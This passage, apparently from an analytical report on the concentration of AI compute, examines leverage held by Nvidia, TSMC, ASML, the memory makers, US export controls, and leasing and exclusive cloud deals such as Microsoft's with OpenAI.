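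Nvidia has reserved much of this capacity. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* relays a DigiTimes report that the company booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of the total. The benchmarks above imply a total of only about a million wafers, which would give Nvidia around 80%. That seems too high for a company with about two-thirds of the compute sold, so total capacity is probably larger than the benchmarks imply.

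Nvidia has also been ordering supplies much further ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate. Nvidia has good reason to order early if it expects to keep growing, but its orders also leave less capacity for competitors.

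If TSMC were using its full power over designers, it would turn some of them away or take much more of the profit. It doesn't yet seem to be taking most of the profit. TSMC's revenue from all its customers was about $40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Nvidia alone had $96 billion in revenue in roughly the same period. TSMC may be starting to push harder. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply chain sources heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more explicitly on its October earnings call. Unnamed sources' impressions of a call are weak evidence, and a large price increase would be much stronger. Samsung raised its prices for advanced processes in the second quarter of 2026 despite being a distant second to TSMC, which suggests that customers have few alternatives.

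TSMC depends on suppliers of its own. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. If ASML stopped selling them, TSMC could keep using the machines it has, as long as it could get parts and service, but it couldn't expand for long. A halt at TSMC would affect buyers sooner, within months, because TSMC finishes a processor roughly 10 weeks before the complete AI chip is sold.

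The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China, so SMIC has to make Huawei's processors without them. The smaller dies in Huawei's 2026 chips are probably one result. The government is using the power of ASML's monopoly, and ASML loses sales because of it.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory outside China: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix is the largest. Micron earned nearly $2 billion from this memory in the quarter that ended in August 2025, a little over a fifth of the whole market by Epoch AI's estimates.

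Memory makers exert their power through prices, and Nvidia's costs are rising. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% to 72% next quarter. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that would mean about $4 billion less gross profit than at the previous margin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that higher costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Memory is a likely cause, because 蘇 describes a shortage of every type, but a new product generation can also lower margins temporarily. If Nvidia passes the increase on, its customers will pay for the memory makers' pricing power.

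### The United States as a single holder

The US government has legal authority over AI compute through the companies that design the chips, the companies that own them, and the chips' location. American companies designed 97% of the capacity in Voronoi's figures and own at least 78% of the world's stock, and 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together, but a chip outside one kind of authority is often subject to another.

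Export licenses are the most direct form of leverage. A company needs permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security to ship a restricted chip to certain countries, and the bureau can refuse, delay or attach conditions. US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying Huawei.

The US government has used this power to restrict chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 there. Before the ban, the chip had brought Nvidia $4.6 billion in that spring quarter, about 13% of its sales of AI computing hardware. At the end of the year, Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock that it probably meant to sell to Chinese customers once exports were approved, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Those chips equal about 3.5% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by then, and one and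 a half times all the AI compute China had legally imported since 2020.

In November 2026, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from AI computing hardware for Chinese data centers in its forecast for the next quarter. US export restrictions were only part of the reason, as Chinese buyers were reportedly avoiding American chips even where licenses existed.

The US government can use export licenses to control where chips go, but it would need other powers to control what American companies do with the chips they keep. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before other work. An order that made a cloud company give up capacity or made a developer stop a training run would be the strongest evidence of control, and a much larger intervention than stopping Nvidia from selling to China.

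It is reasonable to treat American compute as one bloc when asking which other countries can get it. Google and Microsoft compete for customers, but both must follow the same export rules, so neither can offer a foreign government chips that the US government forbids. The rules also treat American companies as a group, for example by conditionally exempting them from the new licenses for Southeast Asia.

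Treating the members as one bloc makes less sense if the question is who decides what the compute does. The largest members compete with one another, and counting them separately lowers the concentration index from over 5,000 to about 1,250. Courts can also limit what a president does with private industry. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. Elections can replace the people who set policy, and policy can also change between elections. The same administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and opened the way for sales of the much more powerful H200 nine months later.

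The United States also can't supply itself, because its chip designers need Taiwanese factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and mostly Korean memory. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, argues that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Europe's influence comes from ASML, which makes the Dutch machines. Europe has very little compute to contribute. All its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less than Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana.

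Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy also point to limits inside the United States, such as grid capacity, permits and political opposition. Their financial model ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most attractive places to build, mainly because projects there start running soonest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Local officials and power companies influence such delays, so the federal government doesn't fully control even the compute planned for US territory.

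Chinese supply weakens US export licensing only slightly for now. Huawei had 3% of the capacity in Voronoi's figures and has put overseas sales on hold, so a country denied a US license has almost nowhere else to buy at scale. That could change well before Huawei catches up with Nvidia, because a government that wants 50,000 H100e needs only a small part of Huawei's output, if China is willing to export it.

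### Leases, investments and exclusive deals

When a company leases out its chips, the tenant decides what they do, within the contract's terms, until the lease ends. Colossus 1 is the clearest recent case. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the site's roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents, but SpaceXAI can't train its own models on them while Anthropic rents the whole site.

Long leases matter more when the world's stock of compute is growing rapidly. The investors buying TPUs for Anthropic plan to lease them to it for five years. If the world's stock grew 2.7 times a year for that long, the chips' share of it would fall to less than 1% of its original level by the time the lease ended. Growth will probably slow, but even at 50% a year the share would fall to 13% of its original level. Anthropic would therefore get nearly all of the chips' strategic value.

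Short contracts give owners more power over their tenants. A tenant whose contract ends in a few months can lose the capacity to a higher bidder, a risk that OpenAI's multi-year contracts protect it from. Owners can also charge more when a customer needs compute quickly. Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. An owner that ended a lease to use the chips for its own models would exercise much stronger control than one that charged a higher price.

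Chip designers can also gain influence by financing their customers. Nvidia both supplies CoreWeave and invests in it. In a September 2025 filing, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy, through April 2032, any cloud capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Such a promise makes lenders more willing to finance a neocloud, which then spends much of the money on Nvidia's chips. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion. Subtracting the $390 billion for suppliers leaves about $150 billion for customers, which is more than Nvidia's revenue in one quarter.

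This financing gives Nvidia some influence over which neoclouds survive and grow, but the CoreWeave agreement doesn't give Nvidia control of the chips. It obliges Nvidia to buy the capacity left over after CoreWeave has served its other customers. A contract that barred a neocloud from buying AMD's chips, or gave Nvidia first claim on its capacity, would be better evidence of control.

An exclusive deal can give a cloud provider control over an otherwise independent developer. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so OpenAI needed its consent to rent elsewhere. Microsoft then kept only a right of first refusal, which gave it the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wanted. It gave up that right in October 2025, in an agreement that also committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI can now choose its other suppliers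 freely, but this commitment is about 15 times what it spent on all its cloud compute in 2025.
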